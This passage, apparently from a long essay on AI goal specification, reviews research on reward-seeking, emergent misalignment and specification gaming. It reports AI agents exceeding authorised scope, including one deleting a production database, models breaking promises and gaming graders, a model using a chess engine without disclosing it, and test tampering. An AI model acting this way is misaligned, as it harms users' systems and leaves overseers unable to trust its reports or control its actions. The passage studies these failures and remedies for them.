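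Barzdukas and colleagues got the same pattern with three other language models, and with policies that differed by reasoning in English or Chinese instead of by name. But they acknowledge that the labels are artificial and don't expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely. They put both characters into the model themselves, and the proposition assumes that training changes the weight on each policy but never the policies themselves. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not that ordinary models contain anything like Alice and Bob.

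The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some evidence from more ordinary training. It predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common each one was beforehand and how much of an advantage it had under the reward. This worked better than using the initial frequency alone. A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would improve, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains over 318 runs. These results fit the idea of re-weighting, although predicting how often a behaviour occurs is easier than predicting which goal produces it.

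### Pursuing the reward itself

The goal "do whatever earns reward" is also compatible with training, whatever the reward is. A model's *grader* is the process that scores its outputs. A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, as Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat that circled the lagoon was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it could cheat on a coding test and holds back only because the grader might notice.

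In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to distinguish an agent that had learned to get the coin from one that had learned to run right. More varied training may not expose a reward-seeking model, because such a model will earn full reward in every training situation if it correctly predicts what its grader will reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the model on opposite stories. In one story, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other story swaps these preferences. If the documents had described only the grader, a helpful model might have followed the grader's preference because it inferred that everyone else wanted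 the same thing. Giving the leaders the opposite preference removes that explanation.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
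|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations using harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law as training went on. Their choices among the other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in some evaluations, but the evidence was mixed in at least two.

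The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one style test, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. The corresponding shifts for another model, Kimi K2.5, were 2 and 15 points.

It is too early to say how general this is. The trend in o3 comes from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. It may not be reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could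 mean only that the set-up needs more work.

One theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to spread is that working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task, whereas a habit such as adding a particular line of code may help with only one. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model, where reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It is partly meant to let researchers test arguments about how traits spread, which until now have mostly been qualitative.

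If varied training favours reward-seeking, that complicates the lesson of CoinRun, where more variety helped. But trying to do what the developers intended also works across many environments, so variety alone needn't favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. Grading errors do favour reward-seeking, because wherever the grader rewards something the developers wouldn't want, a reward-seeking model gets more reward than one that does what they intended.

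### Are most compatible goals bad ones?

In almost any training setup, far more unintended goals than intended ones would earn full reward. Some people conclude that an AI will probably learn an unintended goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this *counting argument* in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which is about AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Many long-term goals would give a system a reason to do that, and only a few goals are the ones its designers want. If training could produce any goal that scores well, it seems more likely to produce one from the larger group.

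Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now gets 20 new pictures. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label them, all compatible with the training examples, and only one is completely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, the chance of a perfect score would be about one in a million, yet networks often do very well on new pictures.

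Belrose and Pope criticise the assumption that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a known reason to favour one. Under that assumption, a goal's probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. In CoinRun, the coin gets a probability of one third if the options are the coin, the wall and moving right, but one half if they are "the coin" and "something else". They also doubt that a network contains a distinct goal that training could pick from a list.

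Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended the argument, replied that they had counted the wrong things, and should count the programs or network settings that produce a behaviour rather than the behaviours themselves. Simple patterns can arise in many more ways than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It could still favour an unintended goal if that goal is simple. Carlsmith had also described a looser version of the argument, in which the large number of bad goals is a reason to take seriously the possibility that an agent learns one, unless something about training steers away from them. That version doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely, but it doesn't produce a probability.

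The maze experiments support Belrose and Pope on the narrow point that the number of possible goals isn't enough to predict which one an agent will learn. An even split was about right for the red and green lines, but it would have been badly wrong for Brown and Young's agents, which learned much more readily about crosses than about black. Predicting what an agent will learn therefore requires studying the network and its training. But the agents didn't favour crosses because the designers cared more about crosses, so evidence that training favours some goals over others doesn't show that it favours the designer's goal.

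The same uncertainty applies to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motivations that would all do as well as possible in training, and says there is no particular reason to single it out. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because some training methods can help the intended motivation score nearly as well.

### Did researchers foresee "emergent misalignment"?

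In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues report a surprising case of generalisation. They gave the language model GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives insecure code without any warning. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

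The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a much broader one, such as "harm the user". The researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code in the answers was still insecure, but the new context made the broader rule a worse fit, and the wider effect disappeared.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result in a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones, and the respondents rated the real findings as highly surprising. Because the results weren't yet public, hindsight can't have affected the ratings.

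The survey still measures something easier than the foresight a designer needs, because it named the result for the respondents, just as Phillips and Cushman named each thing Josh could do. On the other hand, some respondents who were surprised by the result may have thought of it before and decided that it was unlikely.

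## Does a language model that understands intentions remove the problem?

Ullman and Bridgers suggest that most faulty objectives come from a gap between what people say and what they mean. If they are right, a machine that works out what people mean should avoid most of the failures. Language models can now do this for a very wide range of requests. For example, a request for ways to make a colleague smile doesn't rule out heroin, but a model will probably suggest cards and cake.

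### The case that it does

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that language models' understanding of intentions should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify a goal. Barnett was mainly addressing Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2017 talk, Soares had discussed a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, because Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail badly at a task like this, because GPT-4, a leading model at the time, generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said.

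Barnett separates the problem of specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of getting an AI to care about maximising that function. According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers used to describe both as hard, and GPT-4 was close to solving the first. Anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett thinks giving such answers takes more than understanding human values, since an AI that understood them might still lie about them or say nothing.

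A year later, Barnett wrote that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow a subtly wrong goal to its logical extreme. Barnett considers that worry misguided as a description of current systems, because language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a very advanced AI could predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was making an AI *prefer* those things, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get right. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but they were never the main obstacle.

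Barnett answered that the post had explicitly agreed that MIRI expected AIs to understand people. Its claim was that if a computer contains a function that rates outcomes well, an AI only has to care about that function's output, which is much simpler to build in than the whole of human values. A sympathetic summary was that a very short program could now point to roughly human values by asking GPT what is good. A sceptic pointed out that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a model could be part of the system that makes it.)

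Soares's objection has more to do with unforeseen maxima. He argued that answering moral questions as well as a person does isn't enough, because a goal for a powerful optimiser has to remain good when the optimiser pushes it to an extreme. Suppose a model rates a million plans correctly except for one terrible plan, which it rates highest. Someone who asks about a few ordinary plans will almost certainly get good advice, but an optimiser that searches all million for the highest rating will choose the terrible one.

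"Whatever the model rates highly" is therefore another objective U, and it can be under-specified like any other. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to require a model to have better than human-level moral judgement before calling the specification problem solved. Soares thinks ordinary people can't directly state a goal that is safe to optimise very hard either, so a model that matches their judgement does little to show that the problem is solved.

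Much of this disagreement is about how strongly AI systems will optimise. Asking a language model to plan a holiday doesn't involve searching a million plans for the one with the highest rating, so Barnett can be right about everyday requests even if Soares is right about powerful optimisers. But training also optimises, so a model that interprets instructions sensibly could still have learned something unintended from its reward.

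Carlsmith takes a position between the two in a later essay, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. Language models learn early on, from human writing, what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape what the models later try to do, but doesn't guarantee it. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors care about reproductive fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it.

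Carlsmith also accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous if a system optimised extremely hard for them over the long term, but he doesn't think developers need to build such a system. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have somewhat strange motives and still be safe, much as an image classifier can be reliable without processing pictures the way people do. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs with strange motives not to seize power once they are smarter than people.

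### Three ways to miss an intention

Barnett mentions two ways someone can fail to do what you want. Your instructions may not capture your intentions, or the person may not want to follow them. Hart's example of the toy car in the park suggests a third, where you haven't decided what you want. A robot that breaks a vase while moving boxes could be failing in any of these ways.

| What went wrong | The robot and the vase | Would understanding people better help? |
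|---|---|---|
| The robot didn't infer the intention | It doesn't realise that the owner wants the vase intact | Yes, if there are enough clues |
| The robot inferred the intention and ignored it | It knows, but it pursues the reward for moving boxes | No |
| The owner had no settled intention | The owner has never decided how much delay the vase is worth | Only by showing that somebody has to decide |

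The vase breaks in all three cases, so the outcome alone doesn't show which one occurred. This makes the evidence on language models hard to interpret.

### Guessing what a prompt leaves out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that nobody has stated. They focused on developers, who write one prompt (a set of instructions to a model) for every user of a product. For each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. In the main experiment, each prompt stated ten of the requirements, but they checked the answers against all 20. They counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its answers met it.

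GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 guessed unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as including a reminder about visas if the traveller is going abroad.

Conditional requirements are also easy for developers to overlook, because a developer who tries out only a few domestic trips won't notice that a visa reminder is missing. This suggests that models are worst at filling the gaps that developers most need them to fill. Consistent with this, the models guessed 65.2% of the requirements that came from existing prompts, so developers were often writing down things the models would have done anyway. But the comparison with the other requirements, which the models often missed, is not entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues found some of those by looking at mistakes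 that smaller models had made.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may also stop doing so after an update. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce answers that were easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. A developer who was happy with the old answers would have had no reason to ask. Across several updates to GPT-4o and Llama, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

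Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem, because a model may not meet them all when the list is long. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, this fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A few requirements conflicted with others, but the models also missed many that had no obvious conflict.

All three models are old by now. The strongest, o3-mini, guessed the most requirements, so current models would probably guess more. Barnett could also fairly point out that the failures were mild. Forgetting to mention visas to a traveller is a nuisance, but it is much less serious than flooding a room to fill a cauldron.

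### When an instruction doesn't identify its target

Wrong guesses do more harm when a model can act on them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and change files. They used 69 kinds of task from the routine work of running software, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. Each task had 32 versions of the instruction, which combined four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about its target, and two levels of how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The right action and the computer environment stayed the same across versions, so any difference in behaviour should come from the wording.

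The table covers only the runs in which an agent acted, and compares the two ends of each scale.

| Instruction | Did the right thing and nothing more | Changed the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies one target | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Could refer to several targets | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| States the action fully | 50.9% | 31.9% |
| Leaves the action vague | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Mistakes would stay contained | 42.4% | 37.3% |
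| Mistakes would affect shared systems | 43.0% | 37.6% |

Unclear targets did the most harm. Suppose someone says "delete the old one" and three branches fit equally well. Even an agent that understands English perfectly can only guess, and it will pick the right branch one time in three, because the missing fact isn't in the sentence or in general knowledge about people. The agent has to stop or ask. How often the agents did so varied greatly. One configuration using DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked, while two using Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in about half.

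The last two rows are a clearer sign of poor judgement. Almost anyone who gives an assistant access to a live system wants it to be more careful there than on a test system, and shouldn't have to say so. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when mistakes would stay contained and in 64.0% when they would spread. They apparently either failed to infer the wish for extra care or didn't act on it.

Agents went beyond the authorised scope in 16.0% of runs on software-release tasks and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. The infrastructure tasks involved shared settings, so even when a request seemed small, a change meant for one service could affect others. This looks more like a failure to foresee consequences than a failure to understand the request, as the foresight account would predict.

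Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent that was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing, deleted the company's production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. The user had meant the agent to stay within the staging environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that.

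Ji and colleagues report that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the configuration, excluding runs in which the agent did nothing. Across all runs, the range is 27% to 46%. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so neither range estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use. None of the models was a leading company's strongest, and the agents did not have to ask permission for each action, which cautious users would require.

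### A test of chess ability

Chess experiments show how hard it can be to tell whether a model has misunderstood an instruction or ignored it. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without further prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

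One critic of that work thought the instructions were too loose to reveal much about the models. The critic compared them to waving at a patch of ground covered in fallen branches and asking landscapers to clear up the mess. If the landscapers also demolish a spotless white gazebo, something is wrong with how they interpret instructions. But if they clear away your unlabelled sculpture made of branches, you have only learned that your instructions were bad. A defender replied that specification gaming doesn't require a bad motive, since the boat that circled a lagoon for points had none. The defender found the experiment interesting because it gave a sense of how bad instructions have to be before a model goes wrong.

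In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested this by changing the instructions. Hoang first repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the prompt, Hoang told Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against the best chess algorithms, and that only a win would score. The prompt didn't mention using an engine. Astra used the engine Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output.

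Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as doing a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the file at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five. Hoang also looked for the smallest change that would work without forbidding engines or tools. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each.

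| Change to the prompt | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Definition file: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition file: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition file: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition file: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The difference between 20 out of 20 and 1 out of 10 is far too large to be luck, but the smaller differences could be. A model that used the engine in a quarter of its games would have about a 6% chance of not using it in any of ten games, so Hoang's results don't show that any of these wordings is completely reliable.

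Hoang concludes that the original experiment is weaker evidence of cheating than it seemed. OpenAI had trained Astra to use tools, so Astra might reasonably have counted the tools in its environment as part of its ability. Similarly, an accountant taking a test of bookkeeping ability might well use a spreadsheet if the computer had one. When the wording was clear, Astra nearly always gave up the engine and lost, even though, according to the prompt, only a win would score. A model pursuing only the stated score would have kept using the engine.

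Brendan Long, who commented on Hoang's post, concluded instead that a genie that needs extremely precise wording is dangerous, whatever the reason. Hoang could try 41 versions because a lost game of chess does no harm and Hoang already knew which behaviour to look for. Someone who uses an AI for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

Long linked to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which illustrates why correcting a wish afterwards may not work. The Outcome Pump has a Regret Button and strongly avoids futures in which its user presses it. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button. Trying another wording likewise depends on somebody noticing the first failure in time to act.

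These readings are compatible, because Hoang asks whether Astra knowingly broke a rule and Long asks whether people can rely on Astra. If Hoang is right that Astra misread "ability", Astra looks less dishonest but no easier to instruct. I expect most people would see that using the world's best chess player to choose your moves defeats the purpose of a chess test, and Hoang agrees that the original wording reasonably implied that Astra should choose its own moves.

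Hoang's results also can't show whether the definition gave Astra information it lacked. The definition may have told Astra what the test was about, or Astra may have known already and the definition made it clear that the evaluator cared. In echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a pilot study from September 2026, Astra used its opponent's engine in three of ten games. It did so in none of ten games when given a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that didn't mention engines. If the agreement made the difference, Astra could work out for itself that using the engine was dishonest, and didn't need a definition of "ability". But even if the agreement had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time.

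The rate without any help also differed widely between the two studies, at 30% for echohive and 100% for Hoang. Their set-ups differed in several ways, including how much reasoning they had Astra do. So a designer who had run one version of this test couldn't safely predict the result of the other.

### When a model knows and does something else

To show that a model ignored an intention, researchers need separate evidence that it knew what people wanted. The promise-breaking experiment with o3 comes close to providing this, because the fake documents given to o3 described what both its grader and OpenAI's leaders wanted. Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for the broken promises.

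*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a possible case from the training of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model knew that the published answer to a problem was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it, so it reasoned that giving the user the true answer would earn a lower score. N8 Programs reports that the model sometimes deliberately tries to maximize its score in such situations, although its elaborate justifications don't look like those of a malicious schemer.

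Thinking about training can also lead a model to behave better. Another model, GLM-5.3, raised the concern that "dishonest hacks could poison training data" and acted honestly. So a model's understanding of its situation doesn't determine how it will act.

In these cases, a model's written reasoning seems to show what it knew, though it may not fully explain why the model acted. N8 Programs picked the cases out as signs of early scheming, so they don't show how often it happens. They are enough to show that Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and preferring applies to existing models. But Barnett never claimed that models always respect what people want, and these cases don't show that models usually ignore it.

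### What users report

Reports from ordinary use could show which failures are common. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a public collection of 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and a report could belong to more than one.

| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
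| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1.2% |

Overeagerness, which presumably means doing more than the user asked, was about seven times as common as reward hacking. The coding agents also often did too much when an instruction left them room to. Most incidents were minor. In the collection, 40.7% were rated as doing no real damage and 38.1% as causing losses that users could recover from, while 3.4% were rated severe, meaning irreversible or critical.

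These figures can't show how often agents misbehave. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from places such as GitHub, where programmers complain about faults. People who got what they wanted had no reason to write a report, and the collection doesn't count the tasks that agents completed without trouble. For licensing reasons, the published figures also leave out posts from X and records from a separate database of AI incidents. Users may be more likely to notice a deleted file than a test that an agent has quietly weakened, which would make reward hacking look rarer than it is.

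The categories also describe an agent's behavior without covering what it knew. An agent that rewrites half a program after a request to fix one line may have thought the user would be pleased, or it may have known the user wanted a small change and made a large one anyway, perhaps because training had rewarded thoroughness. A single report rarely contains enough information to tell which happened.

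### When nobody has decided

Studies of vague instructions usually need a right answer to compare the model's behaviour with, but sometimes there isn't one. Yang and colleagues say that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because developers have different priorities. They asked three people which requirements were important for each task and kept any that at least one person chose. A travel adviser that leaves out weather warnings may therefore fail one developer but do what another prefers. Models failed to guess a requirement in 58.9% of cases, and some of these failures may reflect such differences between developers.

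Ji and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Each of their tasks has one correct action, but they acknowledge that another action might sometimes be defensible. This matters little when an agent deletes the wrong branch, but more when judging whether an action was broader than necessary, since two experienced engineers could disagree about how much tidying up a request allows.

A model can't infer a decision that nobody has made. The most it can do is notice the choice and ask about it, or make the choice and say so. The chess prompt may have been a case like this. Someone who wants to measure an AI's "ability" may not have considered whether they mean how well it reasons or how well it can win with whatever tools are available. Astra chose to use the engine and didn't mention this choice in its final output. An evaluator who read only that output would have concluded that Astra was superb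 at chess, without learning that there had been a choice to make.

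## What helps people find the gaps or makes systems tolerate them?

Some remedies help people find gaps in a goal before they hand it over, and others help a system behave acceptably when gaps remain. As an example of the first kind, someone who asked before the first chess game how a model could win without being good at chess would probably have thought of an engine and changed the prompt. As an example of the second kind, the model could have asked whether engines were allowed.

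### Imagining that the plan has already failed

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. *The premortem*, a review of the method and its evidence, gives the procedure psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Team members work alone to write down every reason they can think of, then take turns reading one aloud until the list is complete. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

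A team could adapt this to a reward function by imagining that the agent has earned the highest reward ever recorded and that everyone wants to switch it off. The wording matters because projects usually fail for reasons such as bugs and missed deadlines, but the team is looking for ways to succeed on U while failing on V. One explanation Arbital gives is that people don't look for alternatives because they think the goal is already fine, and this exercise might help with that too.

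The idea comes from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. *The premortem* points out that Klein's article nevertheless describes the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*.

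Gallop and Bischoff (2016) compared the quality of the risks people identified using a premortem with those identified using ordinary brainstorming. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded only on contact so that it would also explode near its target. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks using one of the two methods. A panel then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both measures. They were also better at finding risks that people had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

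Premortems may work mainly by getting people to mention what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent said the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem could similarly reveal that a designer knows a walking reward allows odd gaits, without making anyone more likely to think of something as strange as molecular smiling faces.

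Other studies measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less overconfident, but also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A reward designer with the same tendency might list "faulty simulator" and overlook the missing limit on force.

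None of these studies involved a reward function. A premortem also depends on who takes part, since a team of engineers may miss something obvious to a nurse.

### Software that proposes situations

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed software that shows a designer situations in which a reward may go wrong. It works in four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in a few situations.
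2. The software works out which other rewards would fit what the designer has approved so far.
3. It searches a large set of simulated situations for the one where the designer's response would best narrow down those rewards.
4. The designer watches what the robot does there and revises the reward. The process then repeats.

The quantity that the software maximises in step 3 is

information from a situation = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer responds

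Suppose eight rewards are equally plausible. On an empty road, all eight make a car drive the same way, so the designer's response rules out none of them. On another road, four would make the car brake and four would make it overtake, so the response would rule out half of them. The software would therefore propose the second road.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane while avoiding other cars and traffic cones. Fourteen robotics experts from their institution designed rewards over four rounds. The software chose the situations in one condition. In the others, the situations were random or the most difficult, meaning those with cars and cones closest to the robot's car. The researchers then counted seven kinds of bad driving, such as collisions and leaving the road, in situations the designers hadn't seen. Rewards designed with the software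 produced the fewest violations on average, although the study was small and used a very simplified world.

Some of the revealing situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Crowded roads tended to repeat problems that the designers had already solved. Some of the failures that experts rated worst broke none of the seven rules, because the car narrowly avoided a collision. Software that searched only for violations would have missed these failures, since the rules were another incomplete specification.

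The software can only propose situations that its simulator contains. It can find an awkward arrangement of cones, but not a flood unless somebody has added floods to the simulator. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method works best when the simulated situations cover everything the robot will meet in use. If a designer notices a missing consideration, they can add it to the reward, and the software can then reinterpret the earlier designs.

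### AI systems that look for loopholes

A language model can suggest things that aren't in any simulator. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who are building an application, such as a maths tutor, on a language model. The tool suggests harms the application could cause. In a study with 42 participants, people became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. Seven raters assessed the 989 harms collected in the study. Four were co-authors of the paper, and all seven worked on the social effects of AI. They weren't teachers or pupils, so they may have overlooked some harms that a maths tutor could cause.

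Checking whether an AI has found a real loophole is easier when the specification is a set of software tests. A program that passes the tests but doesn't do the job is an alternative realisation. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems repair real software. The extra tests revealed 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 faulty repairs that the benchmark had accepted. This was a practical success because the original tests were already widely used. But each task came with a correct human repair for comparison, which someone writing a new objective usually doesn't have.

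Designers can also find loopholes that nobody could have described beforehand by running an optimiser on the reward in a safe setting and watching what it does. OpenAI's researchers discovered the lagoon in the boat race this way, and running a prompt 20 times showed that Astra would use a chess engine.

A search that finds no gaps is weaker evidence that none exist if the system that will pursue the goal is more capable than the one that searched. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, for example, only the larger networks stranded cars on the ramp. Somebody also has to recognise the fault, which is hard when it doesn't show on video, as with the force the scratching robot applied.

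### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tried to make a robot behave safely when its designer has forgotten something. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross dirt and grass, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and for avoiding grass where possible. In use, the robot comes to lava, which she never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive in.

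Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about V in the situations she had in mind. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there:

P(stated reward | true reward, training map) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" is how good the robot's behaviour on the training map would be, by the true reward, if it followed the stated one. The number β represents how skilled Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then works backwards:

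P(true reward | stated reward, training map) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, training map) × P(true reward)

A resident of Hanoi who hears a request for rat tails makes the same kind of inference. The last term, the *prior*, is the robot's estimate, before it sees Alice's reward, of what people might want.

The training map contains grass, so a reward that keeps the robot off it is evidence that Alice dislikes grass. Because the map contains no lava, the robot would behave equally well there whether Alice hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot's prior about lava doesn't change.

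In an example with invented numbers, reaching the target is worth 20 points and each square of dirt subtracts 1. The direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to the lava square being worth −10, 0 or +1.

| What the robot assumes about lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Worth −10 | 6 | 12 |
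| Worth 0, as in the stated reward | 16 | 12 |
| Worth +1 | 17 | 12 |
| Average of the three | 13 | 12 |
| Worst of the three | 6 | 12 |

A robot that takes the reward literally chooses the direct route across the lava. A robot that is uncertain about the lava but maximises the average score does the same, so uncertainty alone isn't enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards, and it took the detour.

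Worst-case planning also depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it compares them with staying where it is, it may refuse to move whenever it is very unsure. In a preliminary test, comparing routes with what the robot would have encountered on the training map worked best.

The main tests used simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots using inverse reward design generally avoided the lava, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. They did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. None of those labels fitted lava, so there was a good chance that the classifier would label some of it as a target. Leaving a terrain type out of the designer's categories can therefore undermine inverse reward design, even though the method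 is meant to handle omissions.

Another test resembled CoinRun, where the coin and the end of the level always went together. The robot had two sensors that gave matching readings throughout training, but in the test one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice's reward depended on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

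This caution has a drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with a pot of gold. A robot that has never seen gold has no more reason to approach it than to approach lava, so it avoids both. They also note that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

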